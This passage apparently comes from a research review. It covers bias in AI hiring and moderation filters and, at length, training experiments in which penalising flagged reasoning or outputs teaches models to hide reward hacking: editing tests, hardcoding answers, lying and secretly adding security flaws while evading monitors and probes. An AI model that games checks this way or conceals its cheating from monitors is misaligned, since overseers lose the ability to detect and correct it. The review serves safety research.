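| Whole summary | Gemma | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The factual sentences seem to have made the judges' scores more consistent, since whole summaries produced about as much disagreement as the original résumés. But they did not fully cancel out the effect of the fourth sentence. In the tenth of sets where that sentence's agency varied most, scores for the whole summaries spanned at least two points 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for the résumés.

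Some groups scored consistently higher than others when judges read the résumés, but no group had a meaningful advantage when judges read only the fourth sentence. An auditor comparing the groups' average scores on that sentence would find nothing wrong, even though an applicant could pass under one name and fail under another.

Some of that instability is unrelated to names. Nghiem and colleagues found that in 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where a new name produced an unusually large shift, a rerun under the same name did too. Some combinations of résumé and job seem to produce unstable summaries, and changing the name mostly makes the instability worse. This suggests that an employer could cheaply check for instability, without knowing any applicant's race, by running every résumé twice and sending the ones with unstable summaries to a person.

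The résumés differed only in their names, so deleting the names before the models read the résumés would have entirely removed the name effect in this experiment. Deleting names from the finished summaries could not have done so. Deletion would be less effective on real résumés, which also contain proxies for what a name signals. The study used artificial résumés and model judges, so it doesn't show how a human recruiter would react to the same sentences.

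### Filters that treat dialects differently

A filter can also create an unequal outcome even if the model behind it treats everybody alike. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence and traces the concern to Sap and colleagues (2019), who found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the problem lay with the people who had labelled the training examples. Annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

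More recent classifiers have the same problem. The classifier that scored the request for a photograph of an unmade bed at 0.07 scored a version in African American English at 0.69, which is over the threshold. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate 4,616 requests, about half of them harmless, into five dialects. The classifier wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent of the harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4 per cent in African American English and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English, so departing from standard American English does not always raise it. Random typing errors that altered each request about as much as the dialect did could not explain the pattern.

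OpenAI's moderation tool erred in the other direction. It caught 30.0 per cent of the harmful requests in standard English, but 3.1 percentage points fewer in African American English and 4.6 points fewer in Jamaican English. One filter may therefore block harmless images for dialect speakers, while another gives them less protection. The dialect requests were machine translations, which can exaggerate a dialect, although the researchers translated them back to check that the meaning survived.

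Moving a toxicity filter's threshold can't reduce both wrongly blocked messages and missed abuse. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that a widely used toxicity classifier scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. A single threshold for everyone therefore blocks more messages in African American English, even though it looks neutral. Raising the threshold would block fewer of those messages, but Sabadin and colleagues point out that it would also let through more of the abuse aimed at the same people.

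Better training data is more promising. When Kim and colleagues retrained the image-request classifier on equal amounts of all six varieties of English, the dialect penalty disappeared. Enough labelled text in a less common dialect can be hard to find, but giving each variety equal weight during training also helped when the data were unbalanced.

### The same model without its filter

A test of a filtered model measures the combined effect of the model and the filter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Counting the harmful answers that get past Fable's filter does not show how often Mythos would give them. Finding that out requires running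 the model without the filter, as Anthropic did with an earlier model when it measured the 86 per cent success rate.

Filter tests also provide no evidence about decisions that a model returns without text. If a hiring model returns only a score, the filter has no text to check. Generating new answers until a monitor accepts the reasoning is likewise possible only when the model writes its reasoning down.

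## Training experiments that penalise flagged reasoning or outputs

Using a monitor's flags in training changes the model as well as what its users see. In the best-known experiment on this, OpenAI researchers first used a monitor only to watch a model during training, then penalised a second model for reasoning that the monitor flagged (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). The penalised model cheated less, but the monitor stopped catching the cheating that remained.

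### Watching without a penalty

The first model was OpenAI's most advanced at the time. In each task, it had to add a feature to a small codebase so that a set of automatic tests passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, prompted to look for signs that the agent had got around the tests without doing the work.

During training, the agent found two shortcuts that worked on almost every task. Because they earned full reward, they spread quickly. Both left a recognisable trace in the code, so the researchers could find the cheats with a simple text search and check the monitor against the results. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheats when it read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but only 60 per cent when it read just the actions and final answers. For one of the shortcuts, reading the reasoning raised the share caught from 40 to 93 per cent.

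The extra recall came with only slightly lower precision. About 77 per cent of the flags were for one of the two shortcuts, compared with 81 per cent when the monitor read only actions. Some of the other flags were also correct, because the monitor checked for any kind of cheating, while the text search covered only the two shortcuts.

The monitor found one of the shortcuts before the researchers did and the other at about the same time. The researchers then fixed the flaws in the tasks, and both kinds of cheating dropped sharply. Using a monitor this way helps remove the reward for cheating without penalising the model for what it writes. Baker and colleagues point out that even this puts slight pressure on the reasoning, because if developers fix only the flaws the monitor reveals, any cheats it misses keep earning reward. They had not seen this happen.

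### Adding the penalty

For the second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. They made the tests editable but instructed the agent not to change them, which let them count cheating without relying on the monitor. Their software ran the agent's code against the tests as the agent had left them, then undid any changes to the tests and ran them again. They counted a run as cheating if every test passed the first time and at least one failed the second time.

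The count is a minimum because it misses agents that cheat without editing the tests, by writing code that works only for the tested inputs. But when the researchers inspected the runs, they found that editing the tests was the easiest cheat to learn, so they considered the count good enough for comparing agents.

The monitor was again GPT-4o, but this time it read only the reasoning. The baseline agent, trained without a penalty, soon learned that changing the tests was easier than fixing the code, and it cheated more and more as training went on. It wrote openly about the cheating and became more explicit over time, so the unchanged monitor caught a growing share of it, reaching nearly all by halfway through training.

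The other agent earned a reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. Like a penalty subtracted from the reward, this rule makes cheating less rewarding than honest work only while the monitor's recall stays high enough.

Throughout training, the penalised agent produced more honest, working solutions than the baseline, and it cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. When the agent cheated, its reasoning looked like an ordinary attempt to solve the problem. Without the second run of the tests, a developer would have concluded that the agent had almost stopped cheating.

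The near-zero recall applies to a monitor that read only the agent's reasoning. One that also read the agent's actions could have seen the edited tests. Baker and colleagues hid the actions to study the reasoning in isolation, and they say a monitor in real use should normally see everything. Their result is therefore strong evidence that a penalty can make reasoning uninformative, but weaker evidence about how much cheating a monitor with full access would miss.

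### Thirty-two attempts

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as an output filter. At several points in training, they had each agent attempt a task up to 32 times, stopping when the monitor accepted an attempt.

The penalty clearly helped early in training, when the penalised agent gave more honest solutions than the baseline and no more cheats. About a quarter of the way through, the share of the penalised agent's accepted answers that were cheats began to rise quickly, while the baseline's share stayed low.

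By the middle of training, the baseline agent often made 32 attempts at a task without producing an answer the monitor accepted. If each attempt has the same independent chance of being flagged, that chance must be about 98 per cent for all 32 to be flagged half the time. The penalised agent always produced an answer the monitor accepted, and filtering its answers made almost no difference to how often it cheated.

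The baseline agent with a filter could be the better choice for a company that needs reliable code, even though it often returns nothing. The company would notice a missing answer but may not notice a cheat that passes the monitor. However, the filter can require 32 times as much computation per task.

A developer who applies the penalty may not know when to stop training to avoid obfuscation. Baker and colleagues could identify that point only because they had an independent count of cheating, which developers often lack. The researchers recommend against applying strong penalties to the chain of thought and suggest accepting a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly less capable model or higher running costs.

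### Penalising only the output

OpenAI's advice still allowed developers to penalise a model's final answers if the monitor setting the penalty could not see the reasoning. Drori and colleagues (2026) showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that such penalties can also remove signs of the penalised behaviour from the reasoning, and identified two causes.

Training a model not to mention something in its answers can generalise to its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. The model may then become less likely to mention it anywhere.

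The other cause is that the answer depends on the reasoning before it. Imagine that a model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning in 100 runs and leaves it out in another 100. It solves the task every time, for a reward of 1, and loses 1 if its answer mentions the shortcut. The answer does so in 60 of the first 100 runs and 20 of the second, so the average reward is 0.4 when the reasoning mentions the shortcut and 0.8 when it doesn't. Training will favour reasoning that leaves the shortcut out, even though nobody has scored the reasoning.

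The same effect appears in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. For a question *x*, let *z* be the reasoning, *o* the output, *T* the reward for the task and *P*(*o*) the penalty on the output. In its simplest form, training changes the parameters in proportion to

[*T* − *P*(*o*)] × [∇ log π(*z* | *x*) + ∇ log π(*o* | *x*, *z*)].

Here π is the probability the model gives to a text, and each ∇ term is the change in parameters that would make that text more likely. Multiplying out the brackets gives the term −*P*(*o*) ∇ log π(*z* | *x*), which makes the model less likely to repeat reasoning that came before a penalised output.

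Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each cause. To stop generalisation, they used one model to write the reasoning (the "mind") and a separate model to write the output (the "face"). For the second cause, they deleted the unwanted term from the update, a method they call reward targeting. They tried both remedies on open-weight Qwen models in three settings.

| Setting | What the penalty discouraged in the output | Effect on the reasoning | With both remedies |
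|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles whose answer is available only in the program that checks it | Mentioning that program | Fewer mentions, though the model still nearly always gave the right answer | No effect on the reasoning, and reward stayed high |
| Factorising the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
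| Questions with a hint that gives the answer | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions stayed about as common as without a penalty, but reward fell almost to zero |

The puzzles and the hints provide good evidence of obfuscation. The researchers randomised the correct answers, so a model that kept getting them right must have used the source it no longer mentioned. In the polynomial task, however, a model can factorise a derivative without first expanding it, so the penalty may have led it to use another method. Drori and colleagues do not count this case as obfuscation.

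The remedies worked well together in two of the three settings. On the questions with hints, each remedy preserved some of the mentions but reduced the reward, and with both applied the model hardly ever answered correctly. A developer can't yet assume that penalising only outputs will leave the reasoning intact, or that these remedies will protect it without an unacceptable loss of performance.

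### What probes still detect

OpenAI ran its experiment on private models and infrastructure, so outsiders could not repeat it exactly. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reports a reproduction on open models. The reward combined task success with a monitor's verdict. One environment used simple programming problems with honest solutions, while in the other a model could earn a reward only by cheating. The models learned to produce harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating.

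The researchers also trained probes on the models' activations while they wrote their reasoning. The probes still detected cheating with high recall after the monitor had stopped flagging the text. The activations therefore still contained information about the cheating, whether or not the models were using it.

High recall is useful only if the probe rarely flags honest runs. These probes also had an advantage over the text monitor because the models had trained against the monitor but not the probes. If developers added a probe's output to the reward, models might learn to evade the probe too. Two further studies, the Obfuscation Atlas and one by Wong and colleagues, examine what determines whether a training penalty changes behaviour or only hides it.

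### New tasks

If obfuscation were confined to the tasks used in training, developers could limit the damage by penalising reasoning on only a few tasks. One group of researchers tested whether it spreads to other tasks, using two small Qwen models and four kinds of multiple-choice question. Each question came with extra information, such as a leaked score or the user's opinion, that the model was instructed to ignore. The training rewarded the model for using this information and penalised it for revealing that it had. The researchers trained on three kinds of question at a time and tested on the fourth. They also tested the models on medical questions in which the user held a false and dangerous belief.

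The models kept exploiting the extra information on the new questions, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same thing happened when the penalty applied only to the summary after the reasoning. In the medical test, some models endorsed the user's dangerous belief, although the training had included no medical questions.

These examples are the clearest of four training runs, so they show that obfuscation can spread but not how often it does. When the researchers removed the special formatting used in training, the larger model still obfuscated on two of the four kinds of question, did not on a third, and had mixed results on the fourth.

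OpenAI found less transfer with a larger model and a more realistic mix of tasks. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built evaluations to measure how well a monitor can predict specific properties of a model's actions, such as whether the model is cheating. Some resemble paired tests. They add something to the prompt, such as a hint, measure how much it changes the model's behaviour, and ask the monitor whether the addition influenced the model. Others use mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known solutions, and check whether the monitor can tell that the model used one of them. A third group includes programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so passing the tests proves that the model cheated.

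The score is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it leaves unflagged. A monitor with 90 per cent recall that clears 95 per cent of innocent cases scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend directly on how often the model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare a monitor's performance on an agent that cheats constantly with its performance on one that rarely cheats.

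To check that their evaluations could detect obfuscation, Guan and colleagues trained two models to be hard to monitor. They rewarded the first for reasoning that gave little indication of its later actions. Its monitorability score dropped sharply, at first mostly because it wrote much less. They penalised the second for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Its score fell slightly on one of 13 evaluations but not in general.

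These results may be consistent with those from the small Qwen models. Guan and colleagues suspect that the effect was small because the three topics seldom came up in training, so the penalty could rarely apply. In the Qwen experiment, most of the training questions gave the model an opportunity to exploit forbidden information and hide having done so. Obfuscation may spread more easily when a larger share of the training rewards it, but neither study varied that share.

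### Cheating that needs no reasoning

Most of these experiments used cheats that were easy to carry out. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection to *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (Marks, Drori and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the work on output penalties. He pointed out that the cheat probably needed little or no reasoning, that the model trained on a single task, and that honest work could never earn the reward. The penalty was also designed to encourage obfuscation.

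Shah was not alarmed by the numbers either. In the tests where a language model judged the explanations, the penalty score that the judge would have given the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the share of tasks completed fell by 11 percentage points. If hiding the cheat makes a model worse at its task, ordinary training may not favour hiding it. Marks accepted the caveats but reported a run four times as long, in which the score fell to 0.05 and the model completed 87 per cent of the tasks, compared with an average of 82.6 per cent in the original runs. The drop in performance may therefore disappear with more training, although one run is weak evidence. Marks also said the researchers had not had to search hard for a setup that produced the effect.

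Another safety researcher, Tomek Korbak, suggested that penalising a word could make the model less likely to write it anywhere. This could explain the results of the tests that banned a particular word, but it is less convincing for the tests in which the judge assessed the whole explanation.

Baker and colleagues avoid some of these problems in their experiment. Their tasks had honest solutions, and OpenAI used the same tasks to train its leading models. But the cheat was still simple, and they acknowledge that a model may need to reason explicitly to carry out a more complex one. If so, it would be harder to keep the plan out of the text.

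In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested a harder case, in which both parts of the task benefited from reasoning. They trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve programming problems while secretly adding a security flaw to the code. The model learned to evade a monitor that read its reasoning and, separately, one that read only its code. When it had to evade both at once, it could not use reasoning to add flaws more successfully without the reasoning monitor detecting it. The training largely failed to produce subtle, harmful reasoning, even though the reward explicitly encouraged it.

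This is encouraging for tasks that require a lot of reasoning, but the monitors' prompt contained much of the secret instruction that the model had received, whereas a monitor in real use would have to look for many kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers also used much less computing power than companies use to train commercial models, and they say their results are no reason to start penalising reasoning when training those models.

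Some serious misbehaviour requires little reasoning. In some of their evaluations, Guan and colleagues gave the model broken tools or left out essential information to test whether it would lie about having completed the task. The monitor missed some of these lies, probably because a model can lie without first planning it in writing.

More recent models may also be better at hiding what they are doing. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which a model gets a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one. When Claude Mythos Preview wrote long reasoning, it completed the secret task undetected about 3.8 per cent of the time, while earlier models almost never did. That rate is still low, and having the secret task in the prompt may have made the model more likely to reveal it.

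### Keeping reasoning out of the reward

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect the usefulness of reasoning to monitors. OpenAI and Anthropic now aim not to penalise reasoning directly, but both have done so by accident.

Anthropic's April 2026 report says that the company does not train its models against monitors that read reasoning or activations, and lists two exceptions for Mythos Preview. First, some of Mythos Preview's training examples came from earlier models' transcripts, selected by filters that had access to the reasoning. Second, a technical error let the reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected office tasks, the use of graphical interfaces and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected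 two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models' reasoning.

The same report shows why repeated feedback is a particular concern. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite records of reward hacking so that they would be less likely to alert its training monitor. After a single rewrite, the monitor still detected every hack often enough to raise a severe alert. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 per cent of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because the company does not train against this monitor. Such training would provide this kind of repeated feedback, though usually without the monitor's reasoning.

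*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two earlier lapses. In one, an error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether it wanted to avoid training against the reasoning of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says that a 2025 pilot risk report, which outside evaluators reviewed, supported training changes meant to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

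Redwood Research estimates that a reasonably reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of runs and seeing whether the reward changes. This paired test of the reward code can be run on a large scale and requires no judgement about what the reasoning means.

OpenAI built a system to detect accidental grading of models' reasoning and found cases in its own past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) assesses the company's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, language models that helped set the reward could see the reasoning in 1.5 per cent of the runs used in training. OpenAI concluded that this probably did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the scores these models gave, and monitorability evaluation results stayed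 fairly constant. The company also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no change in its monitorability score.

Redwood Research mostly agrees, and its reviewer says the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the error had raised. But the evidence could miss a rare effect. If the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1 per cent of the affected runs, and the graders marked down only those, the penalty would apply to 15 runs in every million, too few to shift an average score. Companies train their models on such a large scale that even this might teach a model not to mention such goals. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that training suppressed this kind of evidence.

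The problem continued into the summer. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic's next risk report estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7 per cent of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1 per cent.

Even perfect controls would not guarantee that reasoning stays informative. Guan and colleagues found little cause for alarm in two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which put no direct pressure on the reasoning. Monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip midway through the second. OpenAI was less optimistic by November 2026. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning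 and training on other models' text can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests.

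Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about what the model will produce. The method uses no monitor, so there is none for the model to evade. They tested it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, including one that had learned to obfuscate by training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. A commercial model whose reasoning became less informative through years of indirect pressure might be harder to repair.

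## Training experiments on when a penalty changes behaviour

When OpenAI penalised a coding agent for suspicious reasoning, the agent cheated less often than an unpenalised one but hid the cheating that remained. Other researchers have since varied training conditions, such as the accuracy of the monitor and the size of the penalty, to find out when a penalty produces honesty rather than obfuscation. They mostly use small open models, on tasks where they can count the cheating without relying on the monitor.

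### How often a detector must catch a lie

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models on questions that invite a lie. In one example, the prompt records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The reward imitated human raters who prefer a reassuring lie to the truth unless a lie detector, a probe on a model's activations, flags the lie. The model received 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer, and −1 for a detected lie.

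If the detector's recall is *r*, a lie earns 2(1 − *r*) − *r*, or 2 − 3*r*, on average. The truth should therefore score higher whenever recall is above one third. Yet models trained with reinforcement learning lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers when recall was below about 70 per cent. One model trained against a detector with 57 per cent recall lied 93 per cent of the time, while one trained against a detector with 95 per cent recall lied 8 per cent of the time. The models lied more than the average would predict because they settled on the kinds of lie that the detector missed, which earned 2 points almost every time.

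When Cundy and Gleave trained models on pairs of answers written in advance, the models lied in fewer than 25 per cent of answers at realistic levels of detector recall. This method never scores the models' own answers during training, so the models had little chance to learn which lies the detector missed. Developers may be reluctant to use it, since models that train on their own answers usually perform better.

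### Four possible results

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding task in which cheating arises naturally. The model sees a programming problem and one test, and earns a reward if its code passes the test. Hidden tests check whether the code works in general. One problem asks for the sum of the cubes of the first *n* odd numbers, and the visible test expects 28 when *n* is 2. The model can work out the formula, or it can "hardcode" the answer by writing a function that returns 28 for every input.

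The penalty came from a probe that the researchers had trained on chat examples of honesty and deception, none of which involved this kind of cheating. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to each example, and trained the probe to tell from the activations at "Yes" whether that answer was a lie. To classify the results of the model's training, they ran the probe on the trained model and then on the original model reading the same text.

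| Result | Code | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Attempts a general solution | No flag | No flag |
| Openly deceptive | Hardcodes the answer | Flag | Flag |
| Obfuscated text | Hardcodes the answer | No flag | No flag |
| Obfuscated activations | Hardcodes the answer | No flag | Flag |

Obfuscated text usually justifies the cheat in a way that misleads the probe. But a probe for lying can also miss a cheat the model admits to. In one response, Llama-3-70B warned the user that its function was a hack to pass a single test. That code is no better than any other hardcoded answer, but a user who reads the warning won't mistake it for a working solution.

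According to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, activations drifted during training with or without a penalty, and the penalty encouraged only obfuscated text. This fits how such training works. The software treats the probe's score as a number attached to a finished response, and makes responses with a higher total reward more likely. It does not calculate how to change the activations to lower the probe's score for the same response.

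*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found the opposite on another coding task. The models first learned to write cheats that the probe missed, and their activations shifted once cheating had become common. The activations shifted most at the layer the probe read, and did not shift when the researchers discarded flagged responses instead of penalising them. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the shift here. The two studies used different models and probes, which may explain the disagreement.

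### Limiting drift from the original model

Developers often charge a model during training for moving away from its original behaviour. In simplified form, the total score for a response *y* is then

*R*(*y*) − λ · ψ(*y*) − β · log [ π(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*) ].

Here *R* is the reward for the task, ψ is the probe's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The trained model gives the response a probability of π and the original model gives it π₀, while β sets how strongly training discourages the trained model from drifting away from the original. The logarithm, averaged over the trained model's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of this drift.

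Suppose the original model writes a working solution in half of its responses, and a cheat that the probe misses in one of every 10,000. A model that learned to write only such cheats would have made them 10,000 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2. If β is 0.1, the limit on drift subtracts 0.92 from that model's reward, nearly all of the 1 point it earns for passing the test. Writing only working solutions would subtract 0.07. If β is 0.0001, both deductions are negligible. A strong limit on drift therefore removes most of the reward for switching to unusual cheats, and the penalty can discourage the ordinary cheats that the probe recognises.

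Taufeeque and colleagues reliably got honest models with a β of 0.1 and a large enough penalty. These models performed about as well as models trained without the incentive to hardcode. The abstract of *The Obfuscation Atlas* on the website of FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study, contains only the weaker claim that such settings "can yield" honest models.

The limit seems to matter most when the detector is mediocre. When the detector's recall was about 70 per cent, Cundy and Gleave's models told undetected lies in roughly 90 per cent of answers if β was below 0.05, but almost stopped lying if β was high. When recall was about 90 per cent, changing β made much less difference.

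When the limit is weak, random choices in training can determine how often a model cheats. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, adapted the same coding task and set β to 0.0001. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning a model settled on its final answer, because a hardcoded answer is available from the start. They trained Llama-3.1-8B three times against each monitor, changing only the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. The median suspicion score was zero at the end of all six runs. Three of the models cheated in 9 to 16 per cent of their responses, and the other three in 88 to 94 per cent.

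Only the hidden tests distinguished the two groups. The models that cheated heavily had learned to put generic planning first, so they settled on an answer after the monitor's check. Six runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, and even the better models were still cheating when training stopped after 120 steps.

Zhou and Tao also tried a probe that had passed a test on recorded responses. The training software applied the probe at a different position in the text than the test had, and the probe's scores were close to zero from the first recorded step. All three models trained with it cheated in at least 95 per cent of responses.

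### The size of the penalty

A penalty can also fail because it is too small. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, giving 1 point for passing the visible tests and deducting up to λ points depending on the monitor's score. A separate model judged which passing solutions were cheats.

| Maximum penalty (λ) | Cheats as a share of passing solutions |
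|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 1–3% |

When the monitor's confidence is at its highest, a cheat that passes the tests still earns 0.5 under a maximum penalty of 0.5, which is more than an honest attempt earns when it fails. Under a maximum penalty of 10, the same cheat scores −9. The stronger penalty also raised honest passes from 8 per cent of attempts to between 27 and 30 per cent, so the model had not simply stopped passing the tests.

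The strong penalty worked about as well when β was 0.0001, apparently the same weak limit on drift that Zhou and Tao used. The quality of the monitor may explain why the results differ. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on more than 130,000 labelled attempts at similar problems, including many examples of the cheating it was meant to catch. It also read the model's activations. When they used an equally strong penalty from a simple classifier based on word frequencies, the model learned to evade the classifier, and by step 240 of training 46 per cent of passing solutions were cheats.

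The starting rate of cheating is artificially high because the prompt included an instruction to pass the tests "by any means necessary". So the experiment is better evidence about how penalties compare than about how often an ordinary coding model cheats.

### Random errors and learnable errors

Two monitors with the same recall can differ in how easily a model can evade them. For example, each might miss 10 of every 100 cheats. If one misses them at random, every cheat has a 90 per cent chance of being caught, however the model writes it. But if the other misses every cheat written in a certain style, a model that adopts that style will never be caught.

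Wong and colleagues tested the effect of this difference. They used Qwen3-4B without written reasoning and repeated each experiment with ten seeds. In their coding task, the model could cheat by replacing the function that tested its code. They compared simulated monitors with two real ones, a probe and a language-model judge. To simulate a 90 per cent accurate monitor, they reversed a random 10 per cent of the true labels.

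Most runs with the real monitors ended in cheating. The simulated monitors with 90 and 70 per cent accuracy matched or beat real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training, both at preventing cheating and at improving the model's honest performance.

The rewards partly explain this. Code that ran earned 0.5 points, passing the tests earned another 3, and a flag cost 3. A successful cheat therefore earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it. With a 90 per cent accurate monitor, cheating earned on average

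0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Honest attempts solved the problem about 35 per cent of the time at the stage when cheating usually took off. If all of them ran and the monitor wrongly flagged 10 per cent, they earned

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work was better than cheating by 0.45 points. Because the errors were random, the model could not change the odds by cheating differently.

The same calculation gives a more surprising result for the other monitors. Before training, the judge was about 86 per cent accurate, with recall of 67 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent.

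| Monitor | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for honest attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language-model judge, before training | 1.48 | 1.45 |

The 90 per cent monitor started with much higher recall than the judge, so its success is weak evidence that random errors matter. The 70 per cent monitor is a better test. On these averages, it gave the model a much stronger reason to cheat than the judge did, yet the monitor performed at least as well. This is probably because the judge's figures got worse during training, while the simulated monitor's could not.

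The judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent over three of the runs. The cheats it missed were more likely to come with explanations and other reassuring text. Three other judges that were not used in the training lost 30 to 34 per cent of their accuracy on the same responses. A second judge added as a safeguard may therefore share the first one's weaknesses.

### Changing the tasks and the monitor

Honest attempts score higher on average when problems are easier. Wong and colleagues trained models on a hard problem set, where honest attempts initially succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and an easy one, where they succeeded 49 per cent of the time. Under the 90 per cent monitor, honest attempts at those rates would average 0.8 points on the hard set, the same as cheating, and 1.67 on the easy set. With no monitor, every run on the hard set ended in cheating, compared with 60 per cent of runs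 on the easy set. Training on the easy set for twice as long made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not just delayed the cheating.

Light penalties did not stop the cheating. The heaviest penalties, which rose with the probe's score, made 40 per cent of runs collapse into useless responses that avoided the penalty.

Discarding flagged responses avoided the shift in activations, but some models still learned to cheat in ways the probe did not detect. Even with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in cheating. The labels covered only successful cheats, so the training software kept other responses that replaced the test function, including some that also contained a correct solution. Those responses still received rewards, and replacing the test function became more common.

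Wong and colleagues then tested their most promising changes together on two new tasks. In the first, the model answered medical questions that suggested a diagnosis, and it earned half marks for agreeing when that diagnosis was wrong. In the second, it wrote short biographies, and the reward gave too much weight to the number of facts, which encouraged it to invent some. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more cheats, made the training tasks easier and used a more capable judge. They also discarded responses that the probe flagged instead of penalising them.

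On the medical task, the improved judge cut cheating by 23.2 percentage points and the improved probe cut it by 22.4, both to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. On the biographies, the judge eliminated cheating, a drop of 86.2 points, but the probe cut it by only 9 points. Wong and colleagues describe the successful cases as a return to the level before training.

With the improved judge, about 32 per cent of the biographies' claims were accurate, compared with 11 per cent without a monitor, 23 per cent before training and 49 per cent for a model trained without the loophole. Lowering the medical probe's threshold raised the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flagged in a validation test from 10 to 48 per cent. Few companies could use an output filter with that many false alarms, but a developer may be able to tolerate them in training, where they waste examples.

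### Reasoning that hides cheating without a monitor

A model can also learn to cheat without revealing it even when nobody penalises its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point. One model in each pair earned rewards for doing what the prompt asked, and the other for doing something else. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the prompt asked for a comparison of two answers that people had rated equally, but the reward favoured the answer from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the prompt asked for correct code but the reward went to code that failed some tests.

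Across three models and three tasks, the models with the wrong reward cheated 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5 per cent for the others. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the cheats. On the word-limit task, the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit, even when the answer was three times too long. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

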